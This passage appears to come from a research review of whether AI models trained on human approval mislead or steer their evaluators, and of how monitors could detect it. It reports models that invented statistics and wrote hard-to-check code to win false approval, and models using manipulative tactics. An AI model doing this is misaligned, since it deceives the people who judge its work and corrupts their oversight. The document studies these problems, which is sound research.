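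The model clearly influenced people, but its advice did not make them feel better than a chat about hobbies would have. This is not quite a gap between approval and outcomes, because people can follow advice without approving of it. The researchers also asked whether the advice people had followed made them feel better, which is closer to measuring approval. The answers were about the same in both groups, so this measure of approval agreed with the well-being scores.

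The trial also can't show that the advice was useless. The hobby group talked to the same model and received some advice too, so if both kinds of conversation helped equally, the comparison would show no difference. Advice to see a doctor or apply for a new job might take longer than three weeks to help, or might improve someone's life in ways that a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure. The trial relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

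In one comparison within the trial, more influence went with a slightly better outcome. In half of the advice groups, the model had access to personal details the participant had provided. Participants in those groups were more likely to say they had followed the advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly better.

Flattery may have made people more likely to follow the model's advice, but the evidence is weak. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable association between the model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they split sycophancy into parts, people whose conversations contained more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. However, they ran that analysis only after seeing the data. Participants also helped shape their own conversations, so the flattery may not have caused the difference.

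### A month with a warmer chatbot

A trial that makes the chatbot itself more or less charming avoids that last problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version and, separately, to discuss either personal matters or UK politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

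The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except for the health measures.

| Measure | Average difference (warmer minus colder) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Ratings stayed stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
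| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations, not significant | Difference measured at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Difference measured at the end |

Liking faded, attachment grew and health did not change. The confidence intervals for health exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually collect overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. In this trial, its advantage in ratings was almost three times as large on the first day as after a month.

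The growth in attachment is less certain than the difference in its level, because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The researchers also report that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. About a quarter would show this pattern if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random, independently of each other. Better evidence comes from the randomised comparison, in which about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one.

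Warmth therefore raised approval without improving users' emotional or social health. However, the participants were not necessarily mistaken in saying the warmer chatbot was more engaging, since it did engage them more. Warmth made no significant difference to their ratings of helpfulness, so it did not seem to distort their judgment of usefulness. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have seen no undeserved approval, but thumbs-up ratings might have included some, because people can use a thumbs-up to express either enjoyment or usefulness.

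Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. On a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, the most appealing version was at 0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so developers who train for immediate appeal may still have a reason to make their models warmer.

### Training on evaluators' approval

Participants in the trials by Luettgau, Kirk and their colleagues could enjoy a conversation without deciding whether the model was right. Wen and colleagues instead hired people to judge whether a model's outputs were correct. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and the evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students,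 who received double pay for correct verdicts. The programming task had 10, all students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on human verdicts for the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
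| Reading | Model trained on votes from Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. False approval rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's summary writes these as percentages. Both were relative increases of close to 60%.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. These programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.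 One evaluator accepted a wrong answer and cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than in the models trained with imperfect rewards. The researchers concluded that the imperfect rewards had taught those models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses.

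Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this experiment but began to doubt it when they read the code. Their 2026 paper in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that in the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which for 86% to 88% of the questions didn't contain enough information to find the answer. A model trained this way can learn to argue convincingly but can seldom learn to answer correctly. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

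They then corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. To see which change mattered, they again withheld the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the model in training, but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the choice of model or prompting also affected the original result.

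The original team replied that these limits were part of the design, that real evaluators also work with incomplete information, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw that line. The critics object that the paper never mentions these limits and that the earlier judges had other help in checking the arguments. The critics have the stronger case, because even a hurried evaluator can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do, and a developer would normally try to avoid training on questions the model cannot answer.

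This weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading models. It also makes the comparison with a perfect reward less informative for the reading task, because the other reward came from a model that couldn't see the passage, which is much worse than an evaluator's approval.

The observation that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation. They measured only the accuracy of their corrected version, which still got 28% of the questions wrong. Nobody knows whether evaluators would find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones the model gave before training, so the false approval rate could have risen even as the model improved.

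The programming result is better supported, because its reward came from running the programs on real tests. But the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The ICLR Blogposts re-examination suggests the length limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. The critics looked at this task only briefly and did not retrain the model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

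### Gap, cause and manipulation

| Case | Did approval rise without better outcomes? | What does it show about the cause? | Does it show manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Probably, but OpenAI reported no outcomes | The update as a whole raised approval, but the role of the thumbs signal is unclear | Plausible but untested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Riskier conversations had higher ratings, but outcomes are mostly unknown | Nothing firm | Plausible in some conversations |
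| Luettgau and colleagues | No, reported advice-following rose instead | Discussing a problem led more people to say they followed advice | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes for engagement, no for helpfulness | The chatbot's warmth | Not of judgments about usefulness |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Training with a flawed reward | Yes, in individual examples |

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence of causation, because they changed only the chatbot's manner and assigned people to it at random. Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence of manipulation, because an evaluator relied on a statistic the model had invented, evidently without knowing it was invented. This would count as manipulation even if the model did not intend to deceive. But the researchers did not measure how many of the extra false approvals came from fabricated evidence and how many from errors that were harder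 to find. Faults in the training also make it unclear how often a model trained without those faults would learn to do the same.

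## Why is growing agreement among evaluators ambiguous?

Unlike a false approval rate, agreement among evaluators can be measured without knowing which answers were wrong. It requires only several evaluators' verdicts on the same outputs, so it is attractive to monitor when outcomes are slow or expensive to determine. If evaluators who used to disagree about a model's work start to agree, the model may have influenced them all in the same direction. But there are several other possible causes, most of them innocent.

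### Measuring agreement

When evaluators give numbers, such as the probability that a program works, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. When they give verdicts, the simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict on the same output.

These two measures can move in opposite directions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that ordinary users became more likely to take the same side as an AI model after reading its response. In a fact-checking task, the share of users who agreed with the model rose by 16.7 percentage points. Their beliefs also clustered more strongly at the two ends of the scale, which can increase the variance even when more people are on the same side.

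Pairwise agreement also rises automatically when most verdicts are approvals. Two evaluators who each approved 70% of answers at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If both approved 78%, they would agree 66% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which depends on how often each evaluator approves:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

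The correction for chance can make kappa low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. Suppose two evaluators agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each approved 50 answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each approved 95, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns software for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores on the form of the summaries, although the scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

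Some researchers therefore avoid kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, including PABAK, a prevalence-adjusted version of kappa. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it also rises automatically as approvals become more common. For monitoring, it is better to measure agreement on approvals and rejections separately, an option that *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) describes. In the example with 95 approvals each, 180 of the pair's 190 approvals matched, but none of their 10 rejections did, which matters to a developer worried about false approvals.

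### Six causes of convergence

At least six things can make evaluators agree more:

- Evaluators learn the truth. Once someone explains why a common formula is wrong, they all stop approving answers that use it.
- The developer clarifies the instructions. If some evaluators penalise long answers and others don't, a rule about length will bring them together. Accuracy improves only if the rule is a good one. A rule to approve any answer with citations would make evaluators agree on answers with invented citations too.
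- Evaluators copy one another. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who copy because they think others know better from people who copy because dissent is uncomfortable. The second group may keep their doubts and stop expressing them.
- The items get easier. Evaluators who disagree about subtle errors may all notice a program that doesn't run.
- Dissenters leave. Suppose seven of ten evaluators always approve a certain kind of answer and three always reject it, so that 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree (53%). If two of the three dissenters quit, 21 of the remaining 28 pairs agree (75%), although nobody has changed their mind.
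- The same model influences everyone. In simulations reported in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), artificial agents began in two camps, but after 200 rounds of consulting a shared authority their beliefs were extremely concentrated. A model could have this effect on people by manipulating them or by explaining things well.

Agreement statistics may not distinguish even the best causes of growing agreement from the worst. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and each evaluator independently approves a correct answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. One update makes every answer correct. Another leaves accuracy unchanged but makes wrong answers as convincing as correct ones. After either update, each evaluator approves every answer with probability 0.8, so agreement rises by the same amount.

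| | Correct answers | Approval | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 55% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Every answer becomes correct | 100% | 80% | 68% | 0 |
| Wrong answers become as convincing as correct ones | 50% | 80% | 68% | 0 |

The two updates produce identical figures. Pairwise agreement rises in both cases because evaluators approve more answers. Kappa falls to zero because every answer now has the same chance of approval, so evaluators' verdicts no longer vary together from one answer to the next. For the same reason, collecting more verdicts would not help tell the two causes apart. That requires either data on outcomes or a suitable comparison group.

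### Agreement measures reliability

Agreement among evaluators is evidence that their judgments are reliable, meaning that repeated judgments of the same item give the same result. Reliable judgments can still be wrong, for example when every evaluator has learned the same mistaken rule.

An AI judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 16 AI judges to compare pairs of answers several times, in both orders. Two of the judges agreed with themselves almost perfectly, with reliability above 0.95, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured the same position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time.

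In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) showed that people can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates for some questions, and neither for others.

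Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the variance of the students' estimates, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers scored each group from 0, if the truth lay outside all 12 estimates, to 6, if it lay in the middle, and sharing information lowered this score by about one point. Students who saw others' estimates nevertheless became more confident in their answers than those who saw none.

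A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 10 bugs and three evaluators estimate 4, 8 and 12. After comparing notes they say 7, 8 and 9. The average is still 8, and the truth now lies outside their range. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that applies to any set of estimates:

average individual error = error of the group average + variance,

where both errors are squared distances from the truth. In the example, the error of the group average stays at 4 while the variance falls from 10.7 to 0.7, so the average individual error falls from 14.7 to 4.7. The typical evaluator has become more accurate, but the group knows no more than before.

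In the first challenge to the experiment, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that sharing information had improved the students' individual estimates. The original team agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), explaining that individual error must fall if the variance of the estimates falls and the group's error stays the same. But they argued that an outsider who consults such a group can still be misled by its confidence. Both sides are right, but a monitor should side with the original team because it needs to know whether the evaluators' combined verdict has improved.

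Later research found that the combined verdict sometimes improves. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, arranged people in networks of 40, in which each person saw the average estimate of four others. The typical spread of estimates fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the error of the group average fell from 0.70 to 0.62. Accuracy improved in 12 of the 13 trials. But the spread shrank by 43% and the error by only 11%, so anyone who judged the group's progress by its agreement would have greatly overestimated it.

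Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four such experiments with 2,885 participants to explain the conflicting results (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, 2022). Whether a group improved depended on how its initial estimates were distributed and on whether a few people had most of the influence. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few extreme guesses would otherwise have pulled the average away from the truth.

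This finding offers little reassurance about an AI model that talks to every evaluator, which is an extreme case of concentrated influence. The influential person in Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical model is a random member of the group, whereas training on human feedback selects an AI model for its ability to win approval. The participants in all these experiments were also estimating quantities and influencing one another, rather than judging an AI system's work.

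### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Complete agreement can be weaker evidence than a divided verdict. The evaluators in the table approve a correct answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. If they judge independently, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the answer was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, ten approvals out of ten raise the odds that it is correct to about 18,000 to 1.

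Now suppose there is a 1% chance that some common influence makes everyone approve, whatever the answer's quality. It might be a manipulative model, but it could also be a badly written guideline or a leaked and mistaken answer key. After *n* unanimous approvals, the odds that the answer is correct are

(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01).

For ten approvals, the ratio is 0.116 to 0.010, or about 12 to 1. Ten independent evaluators would almost never all approve a wrong answer, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the common influence.

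With twenty approvals, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. Even a correct answer would get twenty independent approvals only 1.2% of the time, barely more than the initial 1% probability of common influence. After the twenty approvals, the probability of common influence is about 64%. Five approvals would have been better evidence than ten or twenty, with odds of 27 to 1.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police line-ups. They used an earlier experiment in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches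 95%.

They connect this to an ancient Jewish rule under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them condemned. Their model justifies the rule statistically, but the Talmud passage they quote gives a different reason, that the court must wait a day in case someone finds new points for the defence.

The 1% in the evaluator example is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for people who judge AI outputs. Changing it has a large effect on the odds:

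| Assumed chance of common influence | Best odds for "correct" | Odds after 10 approvals | Odds after 20 approvals | Chance of common influence after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 18,000 to 1 | 330 million to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 173 to 1, after 7 approvals | 108 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 15% |
| 1% | 27 to 1, after 5 approvals | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 64% |
| 5% | 8 to 1, after 4 approvals | 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 90% |

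The odds eventually fall for any assumed chance of common influence above zero, but the number of approvals at which unanimity becomes alarming depends on that chance. Assuming the answer is correct, common influence becomes a likelier explanation than independent approval at roughly 14 approvals if its assumed chance is 5%, 21 if it is 1%, and 31 if it is 0.1%.

Other assumptions matter just as much:

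- How obvious correct answers are. If evaluators approve correct answers 99% of the time, twenty approvals are normal. They favour "correct" by 82 to 1, and the probability of common influence rises only to about 2%.
- How strong the influence is. If it makes each evaluator approve with probability 0.9, as in the biased line-ups, twenty approvals out of twenty favour "correct" by 10 to 1. Sixteen out of twenty favour it by about 240 to 1, because four rejections would be unusual under the influence but are typical for a correct answer.
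- Whether the influence is more common on wrong answers. A manipulative model has more to gain from pressing its case when it is wrong. If the influence affects 1.5% of wrong answers and 0.5% of correct ones, twenty approvals leave the odds almost even, and thirty favour "wrong" by more than 2 to 1.

A monitor with many items can count unanimous verdicts instead of guessing how often a shared influence occurs. If twenty independent evaluators judged each of 10,000 answers, half of them correct, about 58 answers would win unanimous approval by chance. If a shared influence made all twenty evaluators approve 1% of the answers, the count would rise to about 157. That excess would be easy to see, but about 120 very obvious correct answers, each approved by 99% of evaluators, would produce it too. The monitor therefore has to compare the count with how often evaluators are unanimous on items of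 similar difficulty.

### Manipulation without convergence

Steady disagreement also doesn't show that evaluators are safe from manipulation, because pairwise agreement doesn't measure which verdict people share. If 30% of evaluators approve a wrong answer, 58% of pairs agree about it. If a model raises approval to 70%, 58% of pairs still agree, although most evaluators now approve the wrong answer. Agreement would have been lowest when approval passed through 50%.

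A model can also push evaluators in different directions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people interact with AI assistants that had particular opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy and more persuasive. The result suggests how a model trained on approval could gain approval by confirming what each evaluator already thinks, though the participants were not working evaluators.

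Suppose two equally large groups of evaluators judge whether policy analyses are fair. One group approves 60% of the analyses and the other 40%. The model then appeals to each group's leanings, and the rates move to 70% and 30%. Overall approval stays at 50%, and so does the rate at which two randomly chosen evaluators agree. Only separating the groups reveals the change, since agreement within each group rises from 52% to 58% while agreement between the groups falls from 48% to 42%.

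Even this pattern has an innocent explanation, because people can polarise without an AI system's influence. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 people one another's answers to factual questions and how confident each person was. In a model they built from the results, repeated influence of this kind could make a group's opinions either converge or split. A developer looking for split effects also has to know which groups to compare, but the AI system may be responding to a trait that nobody recorded.

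## How can steering be told apart from shared learning?

Agreement alone can't show whether evaluators have all learned the truth or a model has led them to the same belief. A well-chosen comparison can, because the truth is the same for everyone, while a model's influence depends on who used it, how much they used it and which way it was biased.

Steering here means that evaluators' beliefs move toward the view the model favors, whatever the facts are. A model can steer people by manipulating them or by giving honest but one-sided arguments, so evidence of steering does not by itself show manipulation.

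### Who used the model, and how much

Evaluators who judge the same items but have not worked with the model can serve as an unexposed comparison group. If verdicts converge only among evaluators who use the model, new guidelines or easier items are unlikely to be the cause, because they would affect both groups.

This assumes that the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment makes that likely, but people who choose to avoid AI tools may already be more sceptical. Nationality can matter too. Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation studies in the UK, the US and India, and responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Unexposed raters in London would therefore be a doubtful baseline for exposed raters in Bangalore.

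The comparison also assumes that influence doesn't spread from one group to the other. If evaluators who use the model write guidance notes for those who don't, both groups' judgments shift together and steering looks like shared learning. The same happens if the "unexposed" group uses another model with the same bias.

People who use a neutral model can be a poor control group, because that model may influence them too. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral model. In part of the results, the neutral model unexpectedly moved people in a liberal direction, which left the liberal-leaning model little room to move them further. Anyone who treated the neutral group as unexposed would have concluded that the liberal-leaning model had no influence.

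A developer can also vary how many of an evaluator's items include the model's explanations, for example none, a quarter, half or all. If beliefs shift further as people read more explanations, the model is probably the cause. The developer must assign the amounts at random, since evaluators who already agree with a model may use it more. If the shift doesn't grow with more explanations, the result is hard to interpret, because the first few may have had the full effect.

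Neither design alone can separate steering from learning. Evaluators who read more of a good model's explanations should learn more from them, and people who never saw the explanations could not have learned from them.

### Questions the model gets wrong

When the model gives a wrong answer, evaluators who are getting better at the task move towards the right answer, while those the model is steering move towards its mistake. An unexposed group is still useful because people and models often make the same mistakes independently. If 20% of unexposed evaluators make the model's mistake and 35% of exposed evaluators do, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest influence.

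*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which learning and influence had opposite effects on participants' bias. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked sadder or happier overall. They began with 150 trials alone, during which a slight initial bias disappeared with practice. In the next 300 trials, they answered, saw a biased AI system's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Interacting with the AI increased their bias again.

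Changing an answer after a second opinion can be sensible, so a more revealing test is to remove the AI and see whether people still make its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports such a test, in which participants classified images in a simulated medical task using flawed recommendations from a fictitious AI system. When they later worked without help, they made the same type of error.

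These tests need a trusted answer key, and they can't distinguish manipulation from excessive trust. If a model has been right 95% of the time, an evaluator has some reason to defer to it on a hard item, even if the model has done nothing to distort her judgment.

### Versions that lean opposite ways

Randomly assigning evaluators to versions of a model with opposite leans is the most direct way to tell steering from learning. The two groups' beliefs will diverge if the model is steering them, rather than converge as they would through learning.

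Imagine 400 evaluators rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are that a software library is safe. Their average rating is 50. Half then work with a version of the model that leans towards "safe", and half with one that leans towards "unsafe". Everyone can inspect the library's code and test results.

| | Average with "safe" version | Average with "unsafe" version | Average change across both groups | Gap between groups |
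|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 70 | 70 | +20 | 0 |
| Steering only | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Learning and steering | 74 | 62 | +18 | 12 |

If individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, so a 12-point gap would clearly not be due to chance.

However, pooling the groups could hide this divergence. Suppose that in the steering-only case, the standard deviation within each group falls from 20 points to 10. Across all 400 evaluators, it falls from 20 to about 14, so an overall measure would show growing agreement even though the two versions were moving the groups apart.

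The design detects only influence that differs between versions. The average change of 18 points in the last row looks like learning, but it could also come from flattery that both versions use. The versions must also be equally capable apart from their lean. On a factual question, a gap between the groups may mean that one has learned the truth and the other has been misled, and an answer key is needed to tell which group was misled.

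*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* used this kind of assignment. After a baseline phase, participants chose personality traits for men and women while seeing AI recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. The reinforcing recommendations amplified participants' bias and the challenging ones reversed it. But participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so some may have followed them without changing their beliefs.

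When researchers build the lean into a model themselves, they learn whether a model could steer people, but not whether the deployed model does. To study the deployed model, a developer could find items on which two existing versions already disagree and randomly assign evaluators to one version or the other. The developer should measure each version's lean topic by topic, because an overall average can hide it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that models which looked moderate overall often held strongly partisan positions on particular topics that cancelled out in the average.

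### When influence began on the first day

All these comparisons are harder if everyone has been using the model from the start. For example, suppose evaluators would approve 60% of a model's outputs on their own judgment, but the model influences them into approving 70% from their first shift. If their approval rate stays at 70% all year, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, because the records don't include a period before the influence began.

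Removing the model may not reveal its influence either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who already had it had no detectable effect.

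The researchers traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A study that looked only at people already using the algorithm would have missed this influence. Some of the asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two groups, since people had chosen their original feeds. A feed that ranks posts is very different from a model that explains its answers, but a model's influence on evaluators could last in a similar way, for instance if they kept using a checklist it suggested.

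To tell steering from shared learning, a developer needs people who have never worked with the model, or records from before the evaluators first used it. Older verdicts can be used if the tasks were similar, and evaluators can sometimes re-rate old and new outputs side by side. The easiest precaution is to have every new evaluator judge a set of items before seeing the model. Asking evaluators later what they used to think is unreliable, because the model may have influenced those answers too.

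### Writing assistants with opinions

That problem arose in an early experiment on AI influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 to write alone, 508 to use an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to use one that criticised it. Both assistants used GPT-3, a now very old OpenAI model, to suggest how to continue the text.

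In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. That was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. Shared learning can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

One-sided arguments might explain it, though, and the evidence is mixed. Jakesch and colleagues point out that the assistants tilted people's posts from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. But accepting a suggested sentence would tilt a post without changing the writer's mind. Few people noticed the lean, which is more telling. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed.

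The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. At the end, they asked participants what they had believed before the task, and found that the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two further experiments in 2026 that address both weaknesses (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with suggestions from a model that favoured testing, and some wrote after reading the AI's arguments as a list. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger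 effect than the list.

The comparison with the list is the best evidence in these experiments that the arguments don't fully explain the shift in opinions. It doesn't prove manipulation, because someone composing an essay may think harder about an argument than someone reading it in a list. Exposure is also easy to mismeasure. About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. A monitor that counted accepted suggestions would have classed them as unexposed.

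For the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which supplied the missing baseline. Participants wrote about one of four topics, such as fracking or the death penalty. The opinions of people who received suggestions moved towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not change. The model always favoured the same side of a given topic, so unlike the 2023 experiment, this one did not test whether suggestions could move opinions in either direction on the same question.

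Some participants received a warning about the bias before writing, and others learned about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, so telling raters about a model's bias may not protect their judgment. However, the participants were members of the public writing a single essay, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The writing experiments measured whether people changed their minds. The 2026 evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics. They call this frequency "propensity" and the resulting change in people "efficacy". In the policy conversations, people did not change significantly more when the model used these tactics more often.

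Results were less consistent in the other subjects. In finance, the version told to use manipulative tactics strengthened the existing beliefs of more people than the version with only a covert goal. But it was no better at reversing beliefs or persuading people to invest their bonus money. In health, it reversed more beliefs than the covert-goal version, which strengthened fewer beliefs than static information cards did.

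In policy conversations, appeals to guilt or fear tended to accompany less change, while maligning other groups tended to accompany more. Akbulut and colleagues describe these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Causation could also run the other way, since a model may appeal to fear when a person is already resisting.

The size of the measured influence depends on the comparison group. The information cards were also one-sided, so the experiments show how much more a conversation moved people than biased text did. They may therefore understate the model's total influence. The health cards were unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. Their persuasiveness could partly explain why the model seemed least influential on health.

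Akbulut and colleagues had every participant interact with the model alone, and they say their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. Raters who discuss hard cases with one another might correct a model's influence or spread it, and one-to-one experiments can't show which.

### Measuring shared information

A developer without an answer key might hope to find manipulation in the reports themselves. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested this idea in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses in advance. Two honest summaries of the same article share information about it. If one writer distorts her summary without coordinating with the other, the amount of shared information cannot increase, because of a mathematical result called the data processing inequality.

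Robertson and Koyejo estimate the shared information by showing an AI system pairs of texts and asking whether they come from the same source. The score is

share of same-source pairs it recognises + share of different-source pairs it recognises − 1.

If it recognises 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the others, the score is 0.70. Guessing at random gives about 0.

They tested the measure on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each set, they instructed about 30 AI agents to work faithfully, change only the style, distort the content or make little effort. The measure separated the good-faith agents from the others in all ten sets, by an average of 5.2 standard deviations. An AI judge that rated quality without seeing the source separated them by at least half a standard deviation in only four sets, and in peer review it rated the bad work higher. When it could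 see the source, it reached that threshold in nine.

Judging individual pairs was harder. In translation and summarisation, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one problematic text about 70% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. In peer review the figure was 54%. When the researchers altered surface features of the summaries, such as letter case, the figure for summarisation fell from 77% to 71% at worst.

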